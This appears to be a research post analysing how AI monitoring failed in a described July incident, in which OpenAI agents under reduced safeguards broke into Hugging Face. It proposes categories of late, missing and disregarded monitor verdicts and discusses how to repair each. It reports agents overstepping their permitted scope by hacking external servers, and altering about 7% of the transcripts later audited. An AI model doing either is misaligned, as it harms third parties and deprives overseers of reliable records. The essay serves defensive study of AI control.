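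OpenAI identified the attack on its own systems 22 days after the alert on June 27. It took another day to connect the attack with Hugging Face, which had gone public four days earlier. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

The breach moved much faster than the response. According to Willison, the agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Sabin reports that they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A one-day lag might be acceptable in a monitor that looks for bad habits in a coding agent, but such a monitor would have reported this breach only after the agents had finished.

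OpenAI published its July account of the trajectory monitor on July 20, the day it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI reported that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since redeploying its long-running model. That can be true of the sessions the monitor covered, but it is not evidence about an evaluation that ran without the monitor.

### Late, missing and disregarded verdicts

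The system that reads agents' reasoning wasn't running in the evaluation that involved the July intrusion, so it produced no verdict, and making it faster would not have helped.

OpenAI deliberately left out some of the missing protection. According to its first notice about the incident, the evaluation ran without the classifiers that normally stop hacking because it measured the models' full ability to hack. OpenAI's technical report also mentions disabled safeguards, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards".

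This reasoning applies to safeguards that block an action, because a blocked agent can't show what it is able to do. A monitor that only watches and alerts a person would leave the measurement intact. In a test where agents are supposed to break into things, a monitor that looked for any hacking would raise an alarm in every session, so it would have to check instead whether the target was part of the test, which a real company's servers clearly weren't.

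The June 27 alert came from a conventional cybersecurity tool, and responders investigated it but decided not to stop the evaluation. The alert was neither missing nor late in the sense used here, though OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Tracking a verdict watermark helps distinguish late alerts, missing alerts, and alerts that don't lead responders to stop an evaluation, which each need a different fix.

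| Failure | Example | What the watermark shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late verdict | A review that begins after a six-hour session | It moves, but far behind the agent | Judge during the session, or hold effects back |
| Missing verdict | The July evaluation | Nothing, because no monitor reports one | Refuse to start an agent until its monitor reports |
| Disregarded verdict | The alert on June 27 | It moves normally, with a flag behind it | Decide in advance which alerts stop the agent |

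If the agent can't run without the monitor's progress report, nobody can start an unmonitored evaluation by mistake, and anyone who wants to run one would have to say so.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), which proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, makes a related distinction between coverage and capability. Coverage is whether monitors are present wherever a company deploys its agents internally, and capability is whether those monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue. A test on recorded incidents measures only capability. Even a monitor that catches 95% of incidents where it runs will miss every incident elsewhere. A high overall coverage figure can also mislead. If 99.9% of sessions have a monitor but the exceptions are unusual setups or tests of dangerous abilities, the remaining 0.1% may account for a large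 part of the risk.

The proposal also requires trusting the monitors, which is harder when a company uses its own models to watch its own models. It does not cover sandboxes and blocking, which could limit the damage when detection fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists monitoring alongside alignment, sandboxing and blocking safeguards.

A company can try to fill in missing verdicts afterwards, but this is expensive and the result is incomplete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July incident using about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR relied on AI models to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on computing. That is about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for analysis of some 1.2 million file fragments from the message board.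 OpenAI had to raise METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million so the work could finish in time.

The records may also have changed by the time anyone reads them. Henry cites METR's finding that the agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and that METR couldn't rule out more skillful changes that it had missed. A monitor that copies each action to a separate store as it happens would give later reviewers a more reliable record, provided the agents can't reach the store. That can't be assumed, because the secrets that the agents read inside OpenAI included credentials for the sensors of its cybersecurity tool.

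Some verdicts can't be recovered later. A probe needs the model's internal activity, which nobody normally stores. OpenAI could in principle have recomputed it by running the transcripts through the same model again. But METR couldn't query the research model that had driven most of the intrusion, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. A reviewer could still read the agents' text months later, but without a working copy of the model, probe verdicts would be available only if the probes had run at the time.
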